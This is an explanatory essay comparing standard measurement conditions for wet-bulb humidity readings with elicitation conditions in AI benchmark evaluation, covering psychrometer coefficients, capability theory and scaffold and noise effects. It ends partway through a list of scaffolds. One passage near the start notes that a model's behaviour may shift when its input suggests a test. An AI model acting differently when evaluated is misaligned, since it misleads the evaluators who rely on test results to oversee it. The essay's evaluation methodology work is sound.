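# Standard measurement conditions in meteorology and AI capability evaluation: what wet-bulb readings suggest about fixing elicitation

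## Why a reading can depend on how it is taken

Many measurements depend partly on the thing measured and partly on how the observer sets up the instrument. A standard measurement condition is a set-up that observers agree to use so that they can compare their readings. Meteorologists have long had such agreements for humidity, while evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are still working theirs out. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices in AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

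Suppose that on a warm, nearly still afternoon an observer puts three thermometers in the same air, each with a wet sleeve over its bulb. The observer leaves one in a louvred shelter, whirls another on a handle, and uses a fan to draw air past the third. The thermometers can show three different temperatures. Similarly, an engineer might give one AI model the same hundred questions three times: once with no help, once with an instruction to reason step by step, and once with a tool for running code and permission to make several attempts. The model can get three different scores even though it has not changed. A *measurement condition* is anything about the set-up, other than the thing being measured, that can change the reading, such as airflow or the wording of a prompt.

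Comparing these cases is an argument by analogy. What meteorologists learned about measuring humidity can suggest which conditions an AI evaluator should record, and what may go wrong when two laboratories choose different ones, but it cannot show that a rule that works for air also works for models. Other writing on AI evaluation also borrows from other fields. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons from bridges, medicines and food, while Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, examine the "standards metaphor" and how it helps legitimate governance proposals. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, begins with the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly in laboratory tests and switched back on the road. The Volkswagen case also shows a limit of the wet-bulb analogy, because a model's behaviour may shift when something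 in the input suggests a test, while the humidity of air does not depend on whether it is being tested. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, lists such shifts in model behaviour among the common problems.

### How a wet bulb works

A wet-bulb thermometer is an ordinary thermometer with a wet cotton or muslin sleeve over its bulb, and its reading is the *wet-bulb temperature*. Water evaporating from the sleeve cools the bulb below the temperature of the air. The warmer air then heats the bulb, and the reading holds steady once the bulb gains heat as fast as it loses it. In dry air, the water evaporates fast and the reading settles well below air temperature. The Met Office's *What are wet bulb temperatures and what they are used for?* gives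 the example of a foggy morning, when evaporation stops and the wet bulb reads the same as a dry one. A *psychrometer* is a wet and a dry thermometer used together. The observer calculates the humidity from the difference between their readings, using a formula whose *psychrometer coefficient* accounts for the instrument's design and airflow.

Sunlight, warm surfaces nearby and the thermometer's own stem also heat the bulb, and observers deal with this in different ways. A *thermometer screen* is a louvred shelter that shades the instruments and lets outside air through; the Stevenson screen is the best-known type. Without a fan, the airflow inside depends on the wind. With a *sling psychrometer*, the observer whirls both thermometers by hand to drive air past the bulbs, then has to stop to read them, and the wet bulb starts to warm at once. According to *Measurement of Humidity*, a chapter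 of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) guide to instruments, slings therefore probably read too high and are now used mainly on ships. An *aspirated psychrometer* uses a fan to draw air past the bulbs. In the Assmann, the standard example, each bulb sits inside a pair of polished metal tubes that keep radiant heat off. *Standard Test Method for Measuring Humidity with a Psychrometer*, from the American standards body ASTM, rates the aspirated type as more accurate than the sling.

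None of these is the one official wet bulb. WMO recommends a range of airflow. For screens, it records several coefficients in use and sees little justification for departing from established national practice.

### How a benchmark works

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that the list of questions does not determine how each question is presented to the model. They compare this to testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The tester has to choose not only the vases but also the lighting, how long Kevin may look, and whether he may pick a vase up and feel the glaze.

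For a model, the equivalent of the lighting includes the prompt and the operational context. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses "operational context" to mean the means of access, the settings, the tools, the limits on tokens or queries, and sometimes the hardware. Much of this is part of the *scaffold*, or harness, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. The *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task.

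*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to draw out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or further training. Evaluators may use a *shared protocol*, which is one fixed set of elicitation conditions for every model they compare, or *maximum elicitation*, which is a search for the strongest credible performance under a stated budget. The International Network says that elicitation need not aim at the upper bound. Evaluators may want only the level of ability their question calls for.

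The analogy is weaker here because the boundary between a model and its surroundings is less clear than the one between a thermometer and the air, and it is partly a matter of choice. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly as the mathematical function that assigns a score to each possible next token. They count everything else as background, including the software that splits text into tokens. They call this choice largely conventional, and they accept that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. So an evaluator who replaces a simple scaffold with an elaborate one may be measuring the same model under a different condition, or a different model.

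### Repeatability, comparability and accuracy

A standard condition might provide repeatability, comparability or accuracy. A measurement is repeatable if the same procedure, applied again to the same object, gives the same result. Results are comparable if differences between them reflect differences between the things measured. A result is accurate if it is close to a true value. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, likewise distinguishes precision, the ability to replicate a result, from trueness, the ability to give a true one.

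Suppose the true wet-bulb temperature is 15.0 °C in one town and 17.0 °C in another, and both towns use the same type of poorly ventilated screen, which makes readings 0.6 °C too high. The observers record 15.6 °C and 17.6 °C, and get the same figures when they read the thermometers again a minute later. Both readings are wrong by the same amount, so the difference between the towns, 2.0 °C, is still correct. If the second town then buys a fan-driven instrument that reads correctly, it records 17.0 °C, and the measured difference falls to 1.4 °C, which is 0.6 °C less than the true difference.

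The comparison worked at first only because the error was equal in both places, and identical equipment does not guarantee that. A screen without a fan performs worst in light winds, so the same kind of screen could produce different errors in a calm town and a breezy one. Instruments can also agree and still be wrong. WMO reports an international trial in which Assmann-type psychrometers from ten countries agreed well, provided that they kept close to the original dimensions and had enough airflow. The trial is good evidence that the instruments are comparable, but it would not have revealed a fault common to the whole design.

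Even repeatability takes some work with AI models, because they usually choose their words partly at random. The International Network warns that outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Evaluators therefore run several trials and average the results.

A tight token budget can affect comparisons between models. Suppose it lowers two models' scores by ten points each, from 80 and 70 to 70 and 60. The gap between them is still ten points. But if the second model needs more text to work through a problem, it might lose 25 points and score 45. The gap would then be 25 points, and it would reappear every time anyone repeated the test, even though it reflects the budget as well as the models.

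The comparison in that example is imperfect, because the first town's 15.0 °C was a true value, while the first model's 80 was only its score with a larger budget.

### Quantities with and without a method built in

Thermodynamic wet-bulb temperature is the temperature that air would reach if water evaporated into it until it was saturated, with the air itself supplying all the heat. It depends only on the pressure, temperature and moisture content of the air. WMO states that most wet-bulb thermometers do not read exactly this temperature, and that in practice meteorologists deal with the discrepancy by determining the psychrometer coefficient experimentally. They can do this because thermodynamic wet-bulb temperature is defined independently of any instrument.

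A quantity can be independent in this way even if its definition includes a condition. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which keeps the international vocabulary of measurement, gives the example of a steel rod in its entry *2.3 measurand*. A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. If the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, the definition includes the temperature but doesn't specify a particular ruler. In a room at 23 °C, the rod will be slightly longer than it is at 20 °C, so the reading needs a correction.

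Every measurement presupposes a procedure, including the measurement conditions, as JCGM's *2.1 measurement* notes. A *method-defined quantity* has no value apart from its procedure, which is part of what the number means. Particle size is often such a quantity. An irregular grain has no single diameter, so a laboratory reports the diameter of a sphere that would behave like the grain in a given test, and a different test can yield a different diameter. The ISO specification *Reference materials for particle size measurement* therefore calls for laboratories to document the procedure behind such figures.

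In meteorology, for example, specialists in heat stress use the *natural wet bulb*, which is deliberately left open to the prevailing wind and sun. Shielding it would change what it measures rather than make the reading more accurate.

### Which kind of quantity is an AI capability?

Researchers disagree about what a capability is. On one view, it is a latent property, which scores estimate but nobody observes directly. Harding and Sharadin hold a version of this view. If Kevin can spot forgeries, bad light makes him perform worse but doesn't make him less competent. They argue that a better prompt likewise improves a model's performance without changing its capability. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and they aim to define that word precisely for systems they do not assume to be agents.

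Harding and Sharadin reject the simpler idea that a model has a capability if there are *some* conditions in which it reliably succeeds, though they think practitioners mostly work with it. A model told to output 57 whatever anyone asks will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. The objection matters for maximum elicitation because a long enough search for conditions that produce right answers may find some that produce them for the wrong reason.

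Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put the latent view into symbols. Classical test theory, which comes from the testing of people, treats a score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average zero and have nothing to do with ability. Jo and Wilson argue that nearly all AI benchmarks tacitly assume this, and that AI models violate it. For question *i* they write instead

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

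where *s*, *r* and *g* are shifts that come from the question's wording *x*, from settings *h* such as sampling temperature, and from context *c* such as the system prompt, a model's standing instructions. These shifts are systematic. A thousand repetitions under the same settings will average away ε and leave the rest in place, much as the screen went on reading 0.6 °C high.

To recover θ, Jo and Wilson have to assume that the shifts due to wording average out to zero over the natural ways of phrasing a question. Without some such assumption, they note, no one can separate the ability from the effect of the wording. But deciding which phrasings are natural is a choice of procedure. The estimate also depends on the choice of theory. A plain average gives the same ability to any two models with equal shares of correct answers, while item response theory can rate them differently if they missed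 different questions, because it accounts for how sharply each question separates strong from weak test-takers. So θ depends on its method a good deal more than thermodynamic wet-bulb temperature does.

On the rival view, this dependence on procedure is a merit. Perrier (2025) writes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that what counts as AI capability is "contingent upon the measurement operations and scales we ...". Taken strictly, that makes a score without its procedure as meaningless as a particle size without the name of the test. A score that depends on its procedure can still be respectable. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes that many scales rest on consensus and not on any ground truth.

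*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) falls between the two. Its definition of a capability includes a procedure: average performance, over a given distribution of queries and a given distribution of prompts, must stay significantly above a baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. Yet it separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only by training. Evaluators who count some further training as elicitation would classify some of those absent capabilities as latent.

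The procedural view makes it hard to explain how a test could underestimate a model. Evaluators often complain that one did, and the International Network warns about capabilities that a model possesses but does not display under default settings. If the score is all there is, there is no further capability for the test to miss. A defender can answer that the complaint compares two procedures, and means that the model did worse under default settings than under others a user could easily adopt. That answer works for most purposes, but it will not satisfy someone worried about misuse, who has to consider every procedure a determined user might try.

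On present evidence, it is safer to treat a benchmark score as defined by the method used to obtain it, and to treat any claim about an underlying ability as a further hypothesis. That hypothesis gains support when quite different tests of the same ability agree, or when scores predict performance outside the test. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that most AI benchmarks predict real-world performance poorly and so lack *construct validity*, meaning that they don't accurately measure the more general ability they are meant to measure. An evaluator testing a proposed standard protocol can find that it gives erratic scores, handicaps one model more than another, or predicts badly, but has no equivalent of the thermodynamic value that allows a meteorologist to find that a screen reads 0.6 °C high.

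## What moves a wet-bulb reading: airflow and radiant heat

When a wet bulb in a screen reads 0.6 °C too high, the error has physical causes. Meteorologists can usually tell the direction and rough size of such errors because they can account for the heat that enters and leaves the wet bulb.

### The heat balance of a wet bulb

A wet-bulb reading is steady when evaporation removes heat from the bulb as fast as the air, warmer surfaces nearby and the thermometer's stem supply it. Extra heat from radiation or the stem raises the reading, which narrows the gap between the wet and dry thermometers and makes the air seem more humid than it is.

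A weak airflow also leaves the bulb too warm. Moving air brings heat to the bulb, but it also carries away the vapour around the sleeve, which would otherwise slow further evaporation. A stronger airflow speeds up the heating and the evaporation by nearly the same factor, so if air were the only source of heat, the reading would hardly depend on the wind. But radiation and the stem also supply heat, and they continue to do so in a calm, when evaporation is too weak to remove it as fast.

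A little algebra makes this precise. Let T be the air temperature and Tw the wet-bulb reading. Let e be the vapour pressure of the air, meaning the part of the air pressure that comes from water vapour, and let es(Tw) be the vapour pressure of saturated air at the temperature of the wet bulb. The air supplies heat at a rate h for each degree of difference between T and Tw. Water evaporates at a rate k for each unit of difference between es(Tw) and e, and each gram takes an amount of heat L with it. If air is the only source of heat, the reading is steady when

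h·(T − Tw) = L·k·[es(Tw) − e]

Now let the surroundings, at the same temperature as the air, supply a further amount r per degree by radiation. The left side becomes (h + r)·(T − Tw), and rearranging gives

e = es(Tw) − (h/Lk)·(1 + r/h)·(T − Tw)

The ratio h/Lk barely changes with the wind, because h and k rise and fall together. But r does not depend on the wind, so r/h grows as the air slows. Suppose r is 5% of h in a brisk airflow. If the wind then drops until h is a fifth of what it was, r becomes 25% of h, and the factor (1 + r/h) rises from 1.05 to 1.25. This factor stays finite even in still air, because the cooled air around the bulb sinks and fresh air replaces it.

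Heat from the stem has much the same effect as r. WMO notes that the resulting error is largest in dry air and advises extending the wet sleeve at least 2 cm up the stem.

Direct sunlight heats the bulb at a rate that doesn't depend on the difference between T and Tw, so multiplying that difference by a coefficient can't properly account for it. Observers therefore have to shade the bulb, except in heat-stress work, where they deliberately expose the natural wet bulb so that the reading includes the sun's heat.

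A screen does not remove the problem entirely, because the sun warms the screen. Burt (2022), in *Measurements of natural airflow within a Stevenson screen*, reviews comparison trials going back to the 1880s and concludes that sunshine with light winds often makes the interior 0.5 °C too warm, and occasionally 2 to 3 °C. This can lower or raise the humidity reading. If the air in the screen warms from 20 to 20.5 °C with no change in vapour, its relative humidity really falls from 59% to about 57%. If radiation warms only the wet bulb by 0.5 °C, the calculated humidity is about 4 percentage points too high, based on WMO's figures for air at 20 °C and 50% relative humidity.

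### From two temperatures to a humidity

The usual psychrometer formula has the same shape as the equation above:

e = es(Tw) − A·p·(T − Tw)

Here p is the air pressure and A is the psychrometer coefficient. The product A·p replaces (h/Lk)·(1 + r/h), so A depends on the airflow. Pressures are in hectopascals (hPa), temperatures are in degrees Celsius, and A is per kelvin, which is the same size as a degree Celsius. WMO calls the formula "semi-empirical" because meteorologists find A by experiment, and regards the older name "psychrometer constant" as a misnomer.

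Relative humidity is the vapour pressure as a percentage of what it would be if the air were saturated at its own temperature, or 100·e/es(T). For the saturation pressure, Harrison and Wood (2011), in *Ventilation effects on humidity measurements in thermometer screens*, use an approximation that is good to within 0.5% between −40 and 40 °C:

es(T) = 6.112·exp[17.67·T/(T + 243.5)]

If air supplies all the heat, as in the definition of thermodynamic wet-bulb temperature, A is the specific heat of air (about 1,005 joules per kilogram per kelvin) divided by the product of 0.622 and the latent heat of evaporation (about 2.47 million joules per kilogram). The factor 0.622 is the ratio of the molecular weights of water and dry air. This gives about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per kelvin. All values of A below are in units of 10⁻⁴ per kelvin, so this one is 6.5.

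Real instruments come close to that figure when the airflow is strong. WMO gives a coefficient of 6.53 for a wet bulb in a screen with a fan that moves air past it at 3 m/s or more, although meteorologists have used values from 6.50 to 6.78. They have used 7.7 to 8.0 for naturally ventilated screens with some air movement, and some have advocated values as high as 12 for screens with none. Lower values apply when ice covers the bulb. WMO calls the coefficients for screens "quite uncertain" and presents them as a summary of varied practices going back many years.

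The coefficient A depends markedly on airflow when the air is slow, but levels off at higher speeds. For thermometers of conventional size, WMO finds that at 3 to 5 m/s and above, A is "substantially independent" of the airflow and practically the same for all well-designed psychrometers. An instrument with a fan therefore does not need its air speed set exactly, and WMO can specify a range of speeds.

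These coefficients come from the preliminary text of the 2018 edition of WMO's guide, and later editions appear not to have changed them. The WMO revision for 2023 proposed changes to three chapters of the relevant volume, but not to the humidity chapter. According to WMO's *New editions of the Guide to Instruments and Methods of Observation* (2025), a letter to member states, the 2024 edition changed only the precipitation and radiation chapters in that volume. The coefficients may soon change, however, because WMO's *Preliminary 2026 edition of the Guide to Instruments and Methods of Observation* (2026) lists a "major" update to the humidity chapter, which WMO planned to submit to a session in Geneva on 23 to 27 November 2026.

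### A worked example

Suppose the dry bulb reads 20 °C, the wet bulb reads 15 °C and the pressure is 1000 hPa. Saturated air has a vapour pressure of 17.04 hPa at 15 °C and 23.37 hPa at 20 °C. With A at 6.53, the last term of the formula is 6.53 × 10⁻⁴ × 1000 × 5, or 3.265 hPa. The vapour pressure is then 17.04 − 3.265, or about 13.78 hPa, and the relative humidity is 13.78/23.37, or 59%.

With A at 8.0 the same two readings give 56%, and with A at 12 they give 47%. So an observer who reads both thermometers correctly can still be off by 12 percentage points by choosing the wrong coefficient.

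The calculation also works in reverse. In air at 20 °C and 59% relative humidity, a wet bulb would read 15.0 °C in a strong airflow, 15.4 °C in an ordinary screen and 16.2 °C in still air.

| Airflow past the wet bulb | A (10⁻⁴ per kelvin) | Humidity if the bulbs read 20 °C and 15 °C | Wet-bulb reading in air at 20 °C and 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s or more | 6.53 | 59% | 15.0 °C |
| Natural, with some movement | 8.0 | 56% | 15.4 °C |
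| None | 12 | 47% | 16.2 °C |

All three wet-bulb readings are valid, and each gives a relative humidity of 59% if the observer uses the coefficient that matches it. An error arises when the coefficient doesn't match the reading, for instance when the air in a screen falls still and the observer keeps using 8.0. The bulb then reads 16.2 °C, and the formula gives about 65.5%, more than six points too high.

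A mismatch between the coefficient and the actual airflow causes a larger humidity error in colder or drier air. Burt calculates humidity with A at 7 and at 11, values that roughly span the airflow found inside a working screen. At 20 °C, with the wet bulb 5 °C lower, the two coefficients give 58% and 49%. At 10 °C, with the same 5 °C gap, they give 42% and 26%. If the gap at 10 °C is 7.5 °C, A at 7 gives 16% and A at 11 gives an impossible humidity below zero. In saturated air, both thermometers read the same, so the coefficient makes no difference.

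Harrison and Wood also looked at errors in the thermometers themselves. An error of 0.2 °C in the difference between the two bulbs' readings mostly changes the humidity by less than 8 points, whereas varying A between 7 and 11 typically changes it by 5 to 20. At an ordinary weather station, a better estimate of the airflow may therefore improve the humidity record more than a better thermometer would.

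Below freezing the formula can fail altogether. Water on the sleeve sometimes stays liquid for a while below 0 °C and then freezes, which releases heat that no value of A can correct for. In records from the University of Reading for 1997 to 2008, Harrison and Wood counted 114 occasions when this freezing made the wet bulb more than 0.5 °C warmer than the dry one.

### How little air moves inside a screen

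How well the coefficient 8.0 suits a screen depends on the airspeed inside it, which few people had measured until recently. Burt put a sensitive ultrasonic wind gauge in an otherwise empty Stevenson screen at the University of Reading and recorded 2,423 hourly averages from 13 February to 27 May 2020. The mean airspeed was 0.2 m/s, about 7% of the wind speed at a height of 10 m and 10% of that at 2 m.

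The international standard for such screens assumes an airflow of 1 m/s, but the air reached that speed in only 17 of about 145,000 minutes. It averaged less than 0.5 m/s in more than 99% of the hours, and A changes fastest in that range. For the mean airflow of 0.2 m/s, Burt puts A at about 9.5, well above the customary 8.0.

The trial covered one type of screen at one inland site for just over three months, and a windy coast would give higher figures. The gauge's accuracy at very low speeds is also somewhat uncertain, but a 20% error would still leave the airflow far below 1 m/s.

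Thermometers also respond more slowly in slow-moving air. Burt calculates from an empirical formula that a bare electrical thermometer 3 mm across needs 195 seconds to register 95% of a sudden temperature change when the air moves at 0.2 m/s. The same thermometer in a dry cotton sleeve needs nearly ten minutes. If a wet bulb lagged that much and the temperature suddenly fell by 5 °C at a steady 85% humidity, the calculated humidity would rise past 100% and take about 17 minutes to recover. Burt presents this as a simplified illustration, and it probably overstates the lag, because evaporation helps bring a wet bulb back to equilibrium. WMO states that a wet bulb responds appreciably faster than a dry one of the same size.

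### Measuring the coefficient against the wind

Harrison and Wood set out to replace the fixed coefficient with one that varies with the wind. They began indoors, using a fan to draw laboratory air through a tube about 10 cm wide. The tube held two small electrical thermometers, one of them in a wet muslin wick. A separate instrument measured the dew point of the incoming air, the temperature at which its moisture would begin to condense, and so gave the vapour pressure without using the wet bulb. That left A as the only unknown in the psychrometer formula:

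A = [es(Tw) − e] / [p·(T − Tw)]

They varied the air speed between 0 and 3 m/s, and waited up to ten minutes for the readings to settle when the air was still. They repeated the experiment on three days to cover a wider range of temperature and moisture. In all they obtained 51 values of A, averaged them within bands of air speed and fitted a curve to the averages:

A(u) = A∞ + Ac·exp(−u/umin)

In this formula, u is the air speed, A∞ is the value that A approaches in a strong airflow, and Ac is the amount added to A∞ in still air. The added amount falls to 37% of its still-air value at the speed umin and to 5% at three times umin. Earlier researchers used a power law, which breaks down as the air speed approaches zero, but this curve gives a finite coefficient in still air.

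The field experiment ran from March to December 2010 in a large wooden screen at Reading. Harrison and Wood compared a wet and a dry electrical thermometer with an electronic humidity probe in the same screen, and measured the wind just outside at a height of 2 m. They took readings every second and averaged them by the hour, because a large screen can lag many minutes behind the outside air in light winds. After leaving out temperatures below 5 °C, they had 6,816 hourly values and fitted the same kind of curve to them.

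| | Wind tunnel | Screen outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| A∞ (10⁻⁴ per kelvin) | 6.8 ± 0.2 | 7.4 ± 0.2 |
| Ac (10⁻⁴ per kelvin) | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| A in still air (10⁻⁴ per kelvin) | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 10.8 ± 0.4 |
| umin (m/s) | 0.26 ± 0.04 | 1.30 ± 0.22 |

The two still-air values agree within their uncertainties, and both are a little below 12, the highest value in WMO's summary. The large difference in umin is mainly because the wind tunnel gauge measured the air reaching the thermometers, while the outdoor gauge measured the wind outside the screen. A ratio of five between the two umin values is consistent with air in the screen moving at about a fifth of the outside speed. Burt later found a tenth in a different screen, so the ratio is unlikely to be the same everywhere.

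Outdoors, the coefficient changes little once the wind reaches 3 or 4 m/s. This doesn't clearly confirm WMO's figure of 3 to 5 m/s, which is for air passing the bulb. In the wind tunnel, the curve had almost levelled off by 0.8 m/s, though different thermometers may account for some of the difference from the outdoor result. For someone designing an instrument, 3 m/s looks like a cautious threshold.

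The outdoor curve gives the customary coefficient of 8.0 when the wind at 2 m is about 2.3 m/s. In lighter winds this fixed value is too small, so the calculated humidity is too high. In stronger winds the coefficient is slightly too large. The median wind at that height was 1.75 m/s in Burt's trial at the same observatory, so 8.0 suits somewhat stronger winds than were typical during the trial.

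### How much the correction helped

With the fixed coefficient, the thermometers in the Reading screen gave humidities averaging 1.2 points higher than the probe's. A tenth of the hourly values were at least 2.8 points too high. When Harrison and Wood let the coefficient, A, vary with the wind, the mean bias fell to 0.4 points and the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the differences, fell from 2.0 to 0.8 points.

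They also looked separately at 09:00 UTC, when observers at British climate stations traditionally take their readings. The correction reduced the mean bias at that hour from 1.0 to 0.1 points. The worst tenth of readings were at least 7.3 points too high before the correction and at least 0.7 points too high after it. For a station that takes one reading a day, the large errors on calm mornings matter more than the average suggests.

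The probe's maker quotes an accuracy of 2 points in field use, which is larger than the bias of 1.2 points, so the probe may account for part of the average difference. The probe is less likely to explain the wide spread, which shrank by more than half when the correction accounted for wind. However, Harrison and Wood fitted their outdoor curve to the same measurements they then corrected with it, and a correction usually performs better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

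To test this at another site, they used weekday readings from January 2006 to November 2009 from the Met Office's research unit at Cardington in Bedfordshire. The coefficient again rose in light winds, and the Reading curve passed through most of the confidence intervals. But the correction reduced the moist bias only from 3.3 to 2.7 points, or by about a fifth, compared with two-thirds at Reading.

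Conditions at Cardington were less controlled. The thermometers were liquid-in-glass, the probe stood on a mast outside the screen, and Harrison and Wood had to estimate the wind at 2 m from measurements at 10 m. The distance between the instruments probably did not cause the bias, since air temperatures on the mast and in the screen differed by only 0.03 °C on average. Some other fault, perhaps in the wick, the water or the probe, may have caused most of it. The curve seems to keep its shape from one site to another, but a station that adopts it cannot assume the remaining error is small.

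### Why averaging does not remove the error

Harrison and Wood warn that averaging many readings does not remove the error from calm air, because calm air nearly always shifts the reading in the same direction. For the same reason, averaging does not remove the shifts in Jo and Wilson's equation for benchmark scores.

The error can also distort a long record. Suppose trees grow around a weather station and, over the years, slow the wind at 2 m from a steady 3 m/s to a steady 1 m/s, while the air stays at 20 °C and 59% relative humidity. On Harrison and Wood's outdoor curve, the true coefficient rises from 7.7 to 9.0. If the station keeps using 8.0, the humidity it reports will rise from 58.4% to 60.8%, although only the wind has changed.

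An effect of that size would matter in practice. Harrison and Wood cite British climate projections that suggest relative humidity over England, Scotland and Wales fell by up to 5% between 1961 and 2006. They do not claim that wind produced this trend, and they say it is unclear how much the analysis relied on screen thermometers. A gradual fall in wind would have hidden some of the drying, while a rise would have exaggerated it. Their advice is practical at automatic stations that already record wind along with the two temperatures, but later analysts cannot make the correction where nobody recorded the wind.

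### Screen, sling and fan

The screen psychrometer depends on the weather for its airflow, so its coefficient is the least certain. WMO recommends fitting a fan where possible, to draw air across the bulbs at about 3 m/s. Without a fan, the right coefficient for a particular screen is difficult to find, because a laboratory chamber takes the thermometers out of their usual surroundings, and outdoors the temperature and humidity may not vary enough. Few stations try, which is partly why WMO sees little reason to depart from national practice.

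Whirling a sling psychrometer ventilates it without wind and keeps the wet bulb close to its well-ventilated value, which is 15.0 °C in the worked example. ISO (1985) assigns whirled instruments the same coefficient as the Assmann. The main difficulty is the pause to read the scale, when the wet bulb begins to warm towards its still-air value of 16.2 °C. A rise of only 0.3 °C before the reading increases the calculated humidity from 59% to 61%. Sunlight can add to the rise, since some slings have no shields around the bulbs. WMO tells observers to read the thermometers at once, but a slow observer will still tend to report higher humidity than a quick one.

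With an aspirated psychrometer such as the Assmann, the fan keeps running while the observer takes the readings. The observer wets the sleeve, starts the fan, waits two or three minutes for a steady reading, and then reads the dry bulb, the wet bulb and the dry bulb again. The second dry-bulb reading shows whether the air temperature changed in the meantime. Of the three arrangements, this one controls airflow and radiation best, though WMO warns that the Assmann will not reliably achieve its best accuracy in the field. A strong wind can disturb the fan, and some radiant heat still gets past the shields. The instrument also gives off water vapour, which can affect a nearby hygrometer that it is being used to check.

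The Assmann also cannot readily replace the screen. Burt considers it unsuited to continuous automatic operation, mainly because its wick is hard to keep clean and constantly wet. A dirty wick is a problem for all three instruments. Salt or grime changes the vapour pressure of the water on the sleeve, so the bulb settles at the wrong temperature even in perfect airflow. WMO advises changing the sleeve and wick at least once a week on instruments in continuous use, and more often near the sea or in industrial districts.

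## What moves an AI benchmark score: prompts, scaffolds and computing environment

Evaluators have no theory of benchmark scores comparable to the heat balance of a wet bulb, so they have to find out by experiment which conditions matter. A change that raises one model's score may lower another's.

### How to test a condition

The simplest experiment changes one condition, such as the scaffold, and keeps everything else the same, including the model and tasks. But the result may hold only for the model tested. A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen conditions, which requires many more runs.

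Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models with each of three scaffolds. The tasks were 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the model repairs real programs and automated tests check the result. The minimal scaffold didn't help the model recover from errors. The improved one trimmed the accumulated text and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed, averaged over two runs.

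| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Replacing the improved scaffold with the full one raised GLM-5.1's score by 9 points but Kimi K2.6's by only 1.5. Someone who had tested only Kimi would have concluded that the extra checks hardly matter.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, gives a formula for separating these effects. The score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on a particular run is

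y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is how far the model's average lies from μ, and βₕ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction γₘₕ arises because a scaffold suits some models better than others, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. In Zhang and colleagues' results, μ is 58.1. GLM-5.1's average is almost the same, and the full scaffold's average is 5.1 points above μ, so without interaction or variation between runs, GLM-5.1 would have scored 63.2 in the full scaffold. It scored 65.5, and the other 2.3 points come from interaction or variation between runs.

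Existing leaderboards seldom allow this calculation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) could only weakly estimate the effect of scaffolds from published results, because most scaffolds appeared in just one benchmark. A high score in such data could come from either a helpful scaffold or an easy benchmark.

### How much scores vary by chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the noise by running three models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and repeated every set-up ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation was no smaller at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove it. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within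 the first few per cent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points, so two single runs of the same set-up will differ by more than about 4 points one time in twenty. If the evaluator compares averages of ten runs instead, that threshold falls to about 1.3 points.

With fewer tasks, the noise grows. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports that one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across three runs. Zhang and colleagues had 100 tasks and two runs per combination. If their runs were about as noisy as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, the difference between two of their scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The effect of changing scaffolds, 8.5 to 13 points depending on the model, is large enough to distinguish from that noise. Most of the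 gaps between models in the same scaffold, which are 2.5 to 5 points, could be noise, and so could GLM-5.1's 2.3-point interaction.

Some scaffold effects are far larger than the noise. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model Devstral-2 fixed 63.5% of the bugs with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one, R2E-Gym, each averaged over ten runs. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 3 points higher with R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers had used to train it. The researchers did not investigate why Devstral-2 did so badly with R2E-Gym, and a simple incompatibility may be the cause.

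### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to measure scaffold effects on more general work. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data and compared three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the baseline, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
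- In planner-actor-rater, the same model takes three roles. It plans, carries out the plan with tools, and then judges the answer and sends it back if it is not good enough.
- In planner-then-executor, the model first writes a plan without any tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

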